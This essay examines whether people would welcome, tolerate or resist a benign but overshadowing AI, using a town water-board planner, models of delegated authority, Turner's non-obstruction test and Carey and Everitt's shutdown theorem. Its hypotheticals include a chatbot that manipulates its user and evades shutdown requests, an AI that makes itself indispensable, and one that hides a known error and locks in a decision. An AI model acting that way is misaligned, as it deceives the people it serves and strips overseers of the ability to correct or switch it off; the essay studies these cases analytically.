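# Would People Welcome or Resent a Powerful AI That Overshadows Them?

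## What being overshadowed by an AI means, and how people can respond to it

A very capable AI system could come to have far more influence over what happens than the people, firms and governments around it, without harming any of them. Research on AI risk deals mostly with systems that do damage, through misuse or by escaping control. If a system treated people well, there would still be the question of whether they would welcome it, tolerate it or fight it. Their response would depend largely on what they stood to lose, and a small invented case helps to distinguish the possible losses.

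A town elects seven people to a board that runs its water supply. They decide which pipes to replace, what to charge and how much water to draw from the river in a dry summer. One year the board leases an AI planner from a software company. Its proposals are better than anything the members or their engineers can draft, and after a few failed attempts to improve on them, the members stop trying. They still meet, debate a little and vote, but every plan they approve is the AI's. The pipes leak less, the water tastes better, and nobody has taken anything from the board by force. But the AI now overshadows the members, which means that its gain in influence has left them with much less influence over what happens than they had before.

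### How a board keeps its vote and loses its say

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model how this happens between a boss and a subordinate. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The boss can always overrule the subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does, and their aims are not too far apart, she does better to approve his proposal, because her own choice would probably be worse.

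Let E be the chance that the boss learns enough to choose her own favourite project, which is worth B to her, and let e be the chance that the subordinate learns enough to propose his. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. If studying costs her g(E), she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The water board can serve as an example of the boss, with made-up numbers. Its members understand one decision in ten well enough to choose for themselves (E = 0.1), the planner finds a good plan 95 times in 100 (e = 0.95), and its plans give the board nine-tenths of what the board's own favourite would (α = 0.9). The planner then settles about 86 of every 100 decisions, and the board gets about 0.87B before subtracting the effort of studying. A board that had no planner and worked hard enough to understand half its decisions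 would get 0.5B, so the members do far better with the planner even though they control far fewer decisions.

The formula also implies that the members will stop studying. A little more study is worth B(1 − eα) to them, which equals B with no planner but only about a seventh of B with this one. So the better the advice, the less reason the members have to keep the knowledge they could use to judge it.

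Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates, who need a motive to work, but the part of their model used here requires only that one side knows more and that the two sides' interests roughly agree. The boss in the model cares about results and effort, and the model has no term for minding that someone else decides. We can therefore use it to explain why influence moves to the planner, but not to determine whether the members resent it.

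The nearest real parallel is in the United Arab Emirates, where the cabinet began using 32 AI assistants on 2 September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). The assistants analyse policies and legislation, assess their effects and make recommendations to ministers around the clock. Under its new operating model, the country aims to move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026), a notice from the state news agency, WAM. Emirati specialists interviewed for WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) stressed that the advisers do not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. That assurance concerns ministers' formal authority, but their real authority depends on how often they know enough to act when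 they disagree with the advice.

### Four things the board might lose

Money is the simplest of these. The members draw the same pay as before and, like everyone in town, drink better water, so they are materially better off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relative disempowerment" for the economy-wide version of this, in which people keep substantial wealth while their part in economic decisions shrinks, and the visible prosperity may hide the change. By contrast, a technician at the treatment plant whose job the planner makes unnecessary loses income, but may never have had much influence to lose.

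The members have lost influence over outcomes. A rough test is whether replacing all seven of them in an election would change which pipes are laid or in what order. If it wouldn't, the old members were not deciding much.

Standing is a person's place in the eyes of others, and it can outlast their influence for some time. Suppose no one outside the boardroom knows that an AI planner writes the water board's plans. The mayor still asks the members to open new reservoirs, and neighbours still complain to them about water pressure. Then the local paper reports that the board has not amended a plan in two years, and residents start sending their complaints straight to the planner's help desk. The members' standing falls overnight, although they have no less influence than they had before the article.

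Security from another's interference is the least visible of the four. Suppose the lease let the software company cut the water supply to any district without asking the board. Even if the company never used this power, the board and residents would have water only at its discretion, which some philosophers call domination. A planner that could only print proposals might take just as much of the board's influence but hardly affect this kind of security.

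The board can rely heavily on the planner without having lost its position for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They define permanent disempowerment as beginning only when no realistic way back remains, and it could arrive while people stay alive and prosperous. The water board has not reached that point in its second year, but by its fifteenth, the engineers who could draft a plan by hand may have retired. If so, the members would still have the same right to say no, but using it would mean dirty water. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this drift across whole economies, where people lose the skills they would need to take back command and AI-run infrastructure becomes like a power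 grid, which a country can't switch off without immense harm.

### Three responses that can look alike

The members might respond to being overshadowed in three ways. They endorse the AI if they approve of its presence and would rather have it than not. They acquiesce if they leave it unopposed without approving of it. They resist if they sacrifice something to limit, remove or avoid it.

The chair of the board endorses the planner. She ran for office because the water was bad. It is now good, and she would campaign to renew the lease if it lapsed. The treasurer thinks an elected board should not work like this. But he cannot write a better plan, and he knows that if he voted "no", repairs would be delayed and he would probably lose his seat, so he signs. The minutes record the same vote for both. Aghion and Tirole's model also predicts that both will sign, because an ill-informed boss does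 best to sign whether or not she likes the situation. An outsider who sees years of unanimous votes and no protest therefore can't tell how many of the seven members are like the treasurer.

One way to tell them apart is to make objecting easier by giving the members a secret ballot on whether to end the lease, with a competent human team ready to take over at no cost to the town. The treasurer would vote to end it and the chair would not. Such a ballot is seldom possible in real life. The treasurer may also stop being able to report his own view reliably, since people sometimes come to think better of what they cannot change (psychologists call this rationalization).

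Resistance can also be hard to see. A member who gives up her seat and sues is plainly resisting. An engineer who pretends to forget to send the planner the flow readings it needs is also resisting if he risks his job by doing so, but the minutes will record only a technical fault.

The timing of people's approval also matters. The town may have voted for the planner before it arrived, based on a sales presentation, when refusing was still easy. Five years later, a survey may find that most residents approve. They know what the planner does, which the voters could only guess, but they now depend on it, and living with it may have changed what they want. A town can also give one kind of approval without the other, if it votes yes and later regrets it, or comes to love a planner that a regional government imposed.

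In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people respond to their interpretation of what is coming, as depositors do when a rumour makes them empty a sound bank. Some of the most consequential disruption, he argues, may therefore come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself. He faults Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides into disempowerment with almost no opposition. His historical cases, such as the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, show that organised resistance to new machinery recurs, but they are weaker evidence that it succeeds, since he grants that its direct impact was often short-lived.

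### The AI and whoever runs it

The planner belongs to a company, and a resident can trust the planner but loathe the company. Albania has shown how quickly attitudes to an AI and to the people behind it can merge. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual "minister" for public procurement, and promised tenders entirely free of corruption. Rama said that he was not delegating final decisions to it. El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that many Albanians were sceptical from the start and became indignant when anti-corruption prosecutors put the two officials who had designed Diella under house arrest. Their anger followed allegations against people, and nothing in that account suggests that the software had favoured anyone.

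Owners sometimes deliberately blur the line between an AI and the people responsible for it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. In one, Air Canada responded to a complaint about its chatbot's misleading answers by claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that technology companies benefit when the public treats "AI" as a single thing to fear, because this draws attention away from actual harms and gives the companies more influence over regulation. This claim about motives is harder to establish than the confusion itself. But the confusion alone can spoil a survey question, since a person who tells a pollster that she dislikes AI may mean the software, the firm that sells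 it or the government that bought it.

The same distinction applies to alignment. An AI system is aligned with a person or group to the extent that it pursues what they want, and AI alignment is the field that tries to build aligned systems. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where the system's goals fit those of its operator, from social alignment, where they fit the goals of society at large, including everyone the system affects.

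If the software company built the planner to keep the board's costs down, and it does so by drawing more water from the river, it is directly aligned, but the farmers downstream have good reason to hate it. Kulveit and colleagues likewise conclude that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions will not by itself prevent people from losing influence. A socially aligned planner would leave the farmers their water. Whether it would also satisfy the treasurer depends on whether "what people want" includes making decisions themselves, which a planner that optimises pipes and prices may never take into account.

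### Who can still push back

An AI of this kind would overshadow workers, experts, citizens, officials and whole states, but they would not all be equally able to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues offer the most useful rule for comparing them, which is that a group can resist for as long as somebody needs what it can withhold. They argue that institutions have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without them: states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and firms needed staff and customers.

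Workers can withhold their labour. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists technology employees who have campaigned against contracts, and actors' and writers' guilds that have fought for protection from replacement. Jedlička adds that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled, and so perhaps better placed to organise than the weavers were. That advantage may not last, because a strike does an employer little harm if an AI can replace the strikers. Contracts can weaken workers' leverage even before then. Pi and colleagues note that staff protests ended Google's work on Project Maven, a military contract, but that its later Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government bars the company from withdrawing its services.

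Experts can show that a system is wrong. The board's engineers could have stopped a bad planner in a week, but they have little to say against a good one. Fewer young people will train for the work if they expect a machine to do it.

Citizens can refuse permission for data centres, and in the United States they are doing so. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) describes a February 2026 council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, where more than 300 people turned up and the council voted unanimously to reject a data centre proposal less than two weeks after it became public. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of the year. The group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center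 projects worth $68 billion* (2026). These totals mix cancelled projects with late ones, and the protesters mostly object to noise, land use, electricity bills and water consumption. Citizens can stop a building that needs a local permit, but an AI service that runs from a building in another state needs no permit from them.

On paper, the board is the strongest party in town because its officials can refuse to sign at any time, but they have nothing to put in the planner's place. Pi and colleagues found that institutions gave way quickly when the harm was immediate, when people could trace it to a particular decision and when a cheap alternative existed. Britain's 2020 exam-grading algorithm met all three conditions and was dropped within the year. But in Idaho, people who challenged a formula that set their Medicaid budgets won a court-mandated replacement in 2017, and the state had still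 not fully put it in place when Pi and colleagues wrote, fourteen years into the dispute. A well-behaved planner meets almost none of the conditions that help challengers, because no one is ill, no one has a bill to show a judge, and the old way of doing things was worse.

States can withhold the most, since they make the law and command the police. New York's governor paused state permits for large data centres in July 2026. But states struggle to enforce their laws abroad. Several European regulators have fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it falls outside their jurisdiction. A state that refuses AI altogether must also contend with rivals that use it, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects a modern military without AI to be outmatched. Small states would probably feel that pressure first.

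### Where evidence can come from

No whole society has yet lived under an AI like the planner, so nobody can have asked the same people what they thought before and after such an AI arrived. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that many scenarios of this sort rest on capabilities that no system has demonstrated. Researchers can use theory to work out what people with given goals and information would do, but they have to specify the goals. In experiments, real people give up real decisions to a machine or another person, but usually only small decisions for an hour or so, and their lives are unchanged afterwards. Evidence on attitudes to present AI systems comes from large numbers of people with strong opinions, but most of them could still stop using the products they were judging.

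## Whether people can still reach the goals they had before

Most members of the water board ran for office to get something done about bills, the river, or the shortage of water for new houses, not to be influential. Such a member can lose her say in decisions and still get what she wanted, perhaps more of it than she could have got by herself. Whether she welcomes the planner may depend on how well she can still pursue her goals once it is running.

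In 2020 Alex Turner, an AI-safety researcher, proposed a test of whether people can still reach their goals, which he called non-obstruction. An AI passes if turning it on leaves a person at least as able to achieve every goal on a stated list. Turner wanted to explain why researchers value corrigibility, by which he means that people can correct an AI and that it doesn't manipulate them. The test is also useful for predicting resistance. If an AI passes and people know it, its results give nobody whose goal is on the list a reason to fight it.

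### On or off

Turner describes a game in which a person first decides whether to turn on an AI. In his smallest example, if she leaves it off, she can choose between donuts and dogs. If she turns it on, the AI chooses instead, and it can also choose pancakes, which she could never reach alone. A goal in this game gives each possible ending a score. If the AI always picks pancakes, a person who likes pancakes best should turn it on, but a person who wants a dog should leave it off, because her preferences don't affect the ending once the AI is running.

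Larger games need a measure of how well she can do from a given position. Turner uses attainable utility, the score she can expect on a goal if she pursues it as well as she is able to. Let P be a goal, pol(P) the plan she would follow if she had that goal, and π the AI's way of behaving. V_P(on | π) is then the score on P that she can expect from following pol(P) with the AI on, and V_P(off | π) is the same thing with the AI off. The AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if

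V_P(on | π) ≥ V_P(off | π) for every goal P in S.

The person has only one real goal, but the AI's designers don't know what it is, and she may not know either. Her plan depends on her goal, but the designers must choose a single policy π for the AI in advance. The AI can therefore do well across many possible goals only if it responds to what she does or tells it, or if it leaves her enough control to pursue her goal herself.

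Suppose a resident of the water board's town might want low bills, a healthy river or room for new houses. Without any planner she can reach 6 out of 10 on each. The town can lease AI A or AI B:

| | Low bills | Healthy river | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| AI A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| AI B | 7 | 7 | 7 |

AI A fails the test because it lowers her score on two of the three goals, and AI B passes. If she is certain that she wants low bills, she should still prefer A. If the probability that she wants them is p, her expected score is 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p with A and 7 with B, so she should prefer A only if p is more than two-thirds. At 60 percent, her expected score with A is 6.4, which is slightly better than the 6 she would get with no planner but worse than the 7 she would get with B. This kind of doubt is ordinary, since a tenant who thinks only about her bills at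 thirty may care a good deal about the river by the time she is fifty.

The table also applies to a divided town. If a third of the residents hold each goal and all of them are certain of it, one group endorses A and the other two have a reason to resist it, while all three gain from B.

Turner defines a person's power as her average ability to achieve goals drawn from some range, so an AI that passes his test for every goal in the range can't reduce it. But an AI that reduces no one's average power can still fail the test for some of those goals. A planner that scored 10, 10 and 5 would raise the average from 6 to more than 8 and still leave the third group worse off. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI systems should increase an aggregate measure of human power "softly", without pushing it to the limit. It suggests that this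 might be safer than having them maximise utility directly. That may well be true, but any aggregate can rise while one person's part of it falls, and that person would still have grounds to object.

### The dictator with the right values

Turner counts an AI dictator aligned with its makers' initial values among the AIs that obstruct most goals. This sounds odd, since such a dictator would give its makers exactly what they wanted.

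The difficulty lies in the word "initial". If the makers perfectly describe what they value on the day they turn the AI on, and it takes control of everything and pursues that description faithfully, they might score 10 on that goal. But even their best plan for any other goal would achieve almost nothing, because the AI would be steering the world towards the first. The dictator's scores would therefore look like AI A's, but with many more ones. If the makers forgot something or changed their minds, they couldn't correct it. Their neighbours, who may never have shared those values, would be obstructed from the start.

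Turner pictures the scores as a landscape, with goals along the ground and attainable utility as the height. A very capable AI that maximises one thing produces a spike with low ground all around it. A pocket calculator barely changes the landscape. The best AI would raise the ground nearly everywhere, and in principle it could do so without an off switch. Turner's example is an AI that gives a person a lot of money and then shuts itself down, which helps her whether she wants some outcome or its opposite. An off switch won't help if the AI acts too fast for anyone to press it.

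He still wants people to be able to correct an AI in case they have built the wrong thing, because nobody can be confident beforehand that it will leave people better able to reach their goals. The chair of the water board might agree. The treasurer, who thinks elected members ought to decide, wants control for its own sake and would not give it up even for a better guarantee of good results.

### What an AI must do to pass

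Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally defined Turner's idea and proved what it requires. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot acts first and may manipulate the user, who then asks it to shut down or lets it continue. If she asks it to shut down, it either obeys or gets around the request, for example by opening a new chat window. The chatbot is non-obstructive if she can expect to do at least as well as she would if it shut down, both with her current values and under every listed change to her values and the behaviour that goes with them.

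Carey and Everitt use one version of the chatbot to prove that an AI can shut down whenever it should, by its user's present values, and still be obstructive. This version manipulates its user and does the opposite of what she asks, but it knows what she wants so accurately that it shuts down exactly when she would be better off without it. Judged by those values, it does nothing wrong. But if her values change and she simply wants the chatbot to obey her, her expected utility with it is −1, while shutting it down would have given her 0. The case resembles Turner's dictator on a smaller scale.

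An AI is obedient if it shuts down whenever the user asks. The user is vigilant if she asks whenever she should expect, given the information she has, to be better off without it. Carey and Everitt's main theorem is that an AI passes the test, for all changes in values that don't undermine the user's vigilance, if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant. Both conditions are necessary because, if the AI would ever disobey or let her vigilance lapse, they can construct a goal for which that one failure is as harmful as they like.

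The water board's lease may secure obedience, since the members can cancel it. Vigilance is harder to judge. The definition refers only to what the members know, so they can stop studying the plans and still be vigilant in this technical sense. But the less they know, the more bad plans they will let through, unless they cancel far more often than they need to. The board could be perfectly vigilant by cancelling at every doubt, but it would then have no planner.

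Carey and Everitt also point out a loophole in the theorem. An AI can make keeping it better for people than shutting it down by making itself indispensable. Suppose the town scored 6 before the planner came. Fifteen years later the engineers have retired, cancelling the lease would leave the town with 2, and the planner has become careless and delivers 3. The town is better off keeping the planner, although it has half of what it started with. To close the loophole, Carey and Everitt add a separate condition called caution, which requires that shutting the AI down never leave people below a neutral level of utility. They also note that suddenly switching off an AI that runs a system such as an electricity network could be dangerous, and that a good shutdown would hand control back responsibly. For the water board, that would mean keeping some engineers in practice, and the spending would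 look wasteful in every year when the planner worked.

### Compared with what?

The indispensable planner passes because the world without it has become so bad, and an AI can pass for the same reason without any scheming. If a hostile AI is about to destroy everyone, a second AI that destroys them first has obstructed nobody under Turner's definition, since they would all have scored zero anyway. Turner accepted this consequence and asked readers to interpret "off" with some common sense, by imagining what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month or a year. He later suggested comparing each AI with a fixed starting point, such as the world in the early twenty-first century, rather than with the world at the time someone turns it on.

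He justified the fixed starting point with an example about advertising. In it, people release many AIs that maximise clicks on advertisements, one after another, and each makes everyone slightly less able to pursue their own goals. A weak but well-meaning AI then arrives and helps very little, because so much of the world is already directed at getting clicks. This AI passes a test that compares people's ability to pursue their goals with the day before its release, even though they are still far less able to do so than before the first AI.

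The drift can occur even if every AI meets Turner's condition. The condition needs some tolerance, or trivial losses would disqualify nearly everything. In one exchange, Turner proposed accepting an AI if people kept at least 98 percent of their attainable utility for each goal. If 35 systems in a row each reduced that utility by the full 2 percent, people would be left with less than half of what they started with (0.98 to the power of 35 is about 0.49), though the loss from each new system would seem too small to fight over.

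Real people also have to pick a baseline, and they pick different ones. The chair compares the planner with the brown water she remembers. The treasurer compares it with a well-staffed board that the town could have paid for but didn't. A government may compare having an AI with a world in which only its rival has one, and so prefer having it while wishing that nobody had built it. People with different baselines could agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about whether it leaves them worse off. This also makes survey answers hard to interpret, since "Would you rather have this AI than not?" doesn't specify the alternative, and respondents may imagine different ones.

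### Which goals go on the list

Every AI obstructs the goal that no one ever activates an AI. Turner leaves this goal off the list, along with others he considers silly. Some exclusions are plainly right, such as the goals of a torturer, which he is happy for an AI to obstruct.

But the treasurer wants elected people to decide how the town uses its water, which is a milder and reasonable version of the excluded goal. If the list contains only bills, rivers and houses, AI B passes and the analysis leaves out the treasurer's objection without anyone having answered it. Whoever writes the list can therefore determine much of the result.

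Turner's mathematics does not require this exclusion. His goals assign scores to the endings of a game, and "the board approved its own plan" and "the board approved the AI's plan" can be different endings with different scores, even if the pipes are identical. On the treasurer's goal, having no planner might then score 6 and having AI B might score 2, so B would fail. Turner's condition can therefore cover people who care about who decides, but only if someone asks them beforehand.

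The plan pol(P) needs similar care and should describe what the person would really do, including their mistakes. Suppose a planner offers wonderful results to anyone who studies a 900-page manual and ruins everyone else. The planner passes if the calculation assumes residents will read the manual, but it would do great harm in an actual town.

### When a passing AI protects a mistake

One critic argued that the condition can stop an AI from rescuing people from their own errors. The critic's example was a civilisation about to mistakenly turn the world into a paradise for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles.

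Suppose an old survey greatly overstates the benefits of damming the river. Without an AI, the board would build the dam whichever of the three goals it had, because the survey makes the dam look best for all of them. The dam is actually excellent for bills and poor for the other two goals, so it scores 9, 2 and 2. AI C tells the board about the error, and after a year of rethinking, the board chooses a plan that scores 8, 8 and 8. AI D doesn't mention the error and builds a slightly better dam, which scores 9, 3 and 3. C fails the test because the score for low bills drops from 9 to 8, while D passes. But a resident should prefer D only if she is more than five-sixths sure that she wants low bills.

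The critic concluded that an AI that followed the condition strictly would have to keep quiet about the survey, and might even have to pour the concrete early so that no one could change course after discovering the error.

Turner conceded that his condition protects such high points and that an AI can do better than just meet it. He doubted that such high points would be common, because he expected people without the AI to find some reasonable way of pursuing whichever goal they had. He also stressed that he had offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what people want from AI, not as a rule for an AI to follow. The two agreed that the 98 percent tolerance would handle the likely cases. For example, it would let people stop for a long period of reflection if the delay reduced what they could achieve by less than 2 percent, whatever their goal.

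The tolerance still rules out AI C, whose 8 is 11 percent below 9. A tolerance of 12 percent would allow it, but then six successive systems could more than halve what people can achieve. No single number both allows worthwhile compromises and prevents slow losses, so a town would do better to look at the size of each loss and ask who bears it.

The critic's case also shows that an AI can pass the test and still be unwelcome. Residents who learned that AI D had known about the survey all along would probably be furious, and hearing that they were no worse off than without it would do little to calm them.

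### Whether everyone can gain at once

Turner's test varies the goals of a single person, but in a society many people pursue different goals at the same time, often using the same money, land and water. When these are limited, an AI that helps one person can easily leave another with less.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that very large gains could remove much of this conflict, because even a very greedy division would then leave everybody far ahead. He restated the case in an August 2024 article of the same title in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. Suppose two parties begin with half a unit of resources each. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes nine-tenths of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party with 100 units, two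 hundred times what it had.

Growth on this scale also weakens the motive for greed. Drexler assumes that people value resources roughly by their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same to them. After 50 percent growth, an even split gives a party about 41 percent of the utility gain it would get from taking nine-tenths of the resources. After thousandfold growth, an even split gives it about 92 percent. If a failed grab would leave the party where it began, grabbing makes sense only when the chance of success is above 41 percent in the first case and 92 percent in the second. Failure could also mean a war that leaves both sides worse off than before, which strengthens the case for settling.

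Drexler notes in a footnote that the argument holds only if the parties face something like a single decision about the whole expansion. If the thousandfold growth arrived as seventeen rounds of about 50 percent, and they bargained afresh each time, they would face the old temptation to grab in every round. People therefore have to foresee the abundance and believe in it before it can change how they behave. In 2018, Drexler thought serious policymakers were not able to discuss such prospects.

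Some resources also can't be multiplied. A very capable AI might make pipes, pumps and electricity a thousand times cheaper, but there would still be one river. The farmers downstream would gain from the AI only if cheap energy gave the town another source of water, such as desalinated seawater, or if the farmers were willing to accept payment for theirs. Drexler accepts that a model of resources covers only one side of a complicated reality, and he leaves aside the disruption that great technological change would bring in any case.

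### Wanting more and wanting a larger share

Suppose someone holds 20 percent of the resources in an economy of 100 units. A powerful AI arrives, the economy grows to 10,000 units, and her share falls to 5 percent, so she now has 500 units instead of 20. The AI has not obstructed her if her goal is to have resources, since she has twenty-five times as many as before. But if she wanted to keep her share of the economy, she has lost three-quarters of it, and further growth won't restore it.

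Most people probably care about both their share and how much they have. A simple way to combine the two is to score her situation as log(share) + w·log(total), where w runs from 0, for someone who cares only about her share, to 1, for someone who cares only about how much she has. At w = 1, the score is the logarithm of her own holdings. Her share has fallen by a factor of 4 and the total has risen by a factor of 100, so she comes out ahead if w is more than about 0.3. With a larger economy, a smaller w would be enough. But if w is 0, no amount of growth can compensate her, and the same is true of anyone whose goal is to have more than a neighbour who also wants more.

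Being overshadowed particularly affects people who want influence. A powerful AI can overshadow someone and still help her get clean water. But if she wants a large part in running the town, the AI obstructs that goal however well it behaves, because being overshadowed means losing that part.

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), a project that Turner supervised, Jacob Stavrianos studied power among players who want incompatible things. He used constant-sum games, in which the players' scores always add up to the same total, and measured each player's power by the best score she could expect against what the others actually do. In chess, for example, a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. When two beginners play, each could win by playing perfectly against the other's blunders, so each has a power of 1 and the sum is 2. When both play as well as possible, the sum is 0. Stavrianos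 proved that in any constant-sum game, the players' combined power is never less than the constant total, and equals it when everyone is responding as well as they can to everyone else.

So part of the power that weak players have comes from other people's mistakes. A challenger with no money can win a council seat because the incumbent ran a lazy campaign. If an AI ran the incumbent's campaign and made hardly any mistakes, the challenger would lose that chance, even though nobody had changed the rules or taken anything from them. Stavrianos suspected that power is not scarce in this way when all the players want the same outcome. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats shared goals and opposed goals as the two ends of a range. Most disputes in a town would fall between them, since residents who fight over who chairs the board all want safe water.

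Drexler concedes that people's concern for relative status limits his argument. He thinks great wealth would soften the problem to some degree, because people could keep their relative rank while everyone became richer. In his talk, the billionaires stay at the top and build starships, while the poorest people in the world own orbital spacecraft. He is less hopeful about the desire for power over others, which he calls problematic.

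He also suggests that people object to others' wealth largely because the wealthy tend to use it against them. Someone with that worry wants a larger share as protection. She might be content with her 500 units if she had defences that the holders of the other 9,500 could not overcome. Drexler believes such defences are possible even between very unequal parties, though he says the question needs more study. Even the best defences would not help someone who wants to be among the people who decide, or to stand as high in the town as she used to.

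## Losing standing, usefulness and the right to decide

If the planner saves the town so much money that the board members get a raise, a member could be richer, drink better water and still resent the planner, because the town no longer looks up to her, needs her or lets her decide. An AI can take away someone's standing, usefulness or right to decide without taking the other two. People may still look up to a retired surgeon although no patient needs her any more, and patients may badly need a night nurse who has no rank and little say.

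### Losing to a machine or to a neighbour

Rank is the clearest positional goal, since only one person can be the town's leading expert on water. An AI that outperforms everyone moves each person down a place only if people rank it alongside themselves. If they compare themselves only with other people, as runners do even though cars are faster, their order stays the same however much better the AI is.

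Research on job loss provides some of the best evidence on how people see machines compared with other people. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) compared how people feel when a robot takes over a job and when another person does. They ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). In several of the experiments, participants read about a firm that had to cut costs and could replace its employees with new staff or robots. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge as observers and others to imagine losing their own job, according to Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019).

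When asked about other people's jobs, most participants preferred human replacements, but most of those who imagined losing their own job preferred a robot. Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports that 67 percent chose human replacements for others, against 40 percent for themselves. Big Think gives 62 and 37 percent for one study of 300 people and says that the same people answered both questions, which conflicts with Boston University's account of random assignment. The gap is about 25 points either way, but if assignment was random, the figures compare two groups and don't show that any individual's preference changed. A follow-up with 251 people measured emotions such as sadness and anger and found the same reversal. The researchers also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers, a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon,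 and found that they too preferred to be replaced by robots.

Granulo and colleagues trace the reversal to self-worth. People compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so losing to a machine does less harm to their sense of their own value. The harm was also smaller when participants imagined a human successor who relied on artificial intelligence. But the same people saw a robot as a greater threat to their economic future than a human replacement. According to an account from the Rotterdam School of Management, this is because a worker may hope to catch up with a better colleague, but the gap between her and a robot looks permanent.

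By this reasoning, a board member would feel less humiliated by the planner than by a cleverer engineer from the next town, and more afraid of never getting her old position back. Preferring the planner wouldn't mean she welcomed it, though, because the participants were choosing between two ways of losing a job and couldn't choose to keep it. Fuchs has raised the possibility that employee representatives would fight automation less hard than outsourcing. If he is right, an AI could meet weak resistance from people who would much rather it had never come.

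These experiments date from 2019, when most participants probably pictured a machine on a factory floor. People might be more likely to compare their own standing with that of an AI that talks, argues and seems to have opinions. In one experiment, *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used videos to persuade some participants that robots could have conscious minds. Those participants thought robots a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive (an average rating of 5.06, against 4.08 in the other group), but the two groups hardly differed in how they rated the threat to safety and jobs. Those who saw the videos also expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff, and were more interested in having a robot as a companion. So people can see a machine as a greater threat to human distinctiveness and still like it better. However, these robots were serving people, and may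 be easier to like than an AI that runs the water supply.

The workers who feel exposed have also changed. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that in the United Kingdom and the United States, 40 percent of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. White-collar workers often owe their standing to knowing things that other people don't. The survey question was about job loss, not pride, so we can't infer from it whether they would take losing to an AI as lightly as the participants in 2019 imagined they would.

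### Being needed

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels depict a society that has solved almost every material problem. It has no money, its people live for around four hundred years in perfect health, and artificial superintelligences called Minds run its large ships and habitats. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself is the urge not to feel useless. It deals with this by doing good works among less advanced civilisations, sometimes without their knowledge.

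In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argues that the main thing wrong with the Culture is the Minds. They manipulate people in the novels, but his complaint is that they have taken over the role of main character. He asks readers whether they would prefer the same technology, health, wealth and freedom without the Minds, and thinks they might for this reason. He finds the same fault in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children are supposed to defeat the White Witch, but the lion Aslan musters the army and defeats her, and the children merely accompany him.

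Yudkowsky then turns from the humans' loss of the leading role to their loss of usefulness. The humans need someone to need them, he writes, and the Minds don't. The Culture's good works can't meet that need, since a Mind could do them better and faster. Relieving suffering can't give life a lasting meaning either, because the work ends when there is nobody left to rescue. He concludes that human-level people with human emotions shouldn't have to compete with superintelligences on equal terms. Either the superintelligences stay out of the competition, or someone creates people who don't mind being overshadowed. Only the first option helps people who already exist.

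Yudkowsky would like people to grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace makes for a good life. He also argues that the first superintelligence should, if possible, have no subjective experience, partly so that it doesn't take over as the main character. That might protect people's rank, if they don't compare themselves with something that has no inner life. It would do less for their usefulness, because a planner with no experiences would still make the town's engineers redundant. The engineers would stay useful if the planner left their work to them, whether or not it was conscious.

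He anticipates the reply that nobody can remove the Minds and keep the wealth they produce. If so, he answers, the Minds are a drawback to be accepted for the sake of that wealth. A resident could see the planner the same way. She could endorse it on balance but still consider its presence a drawback, and she would drop it if she found another way to get clean water.

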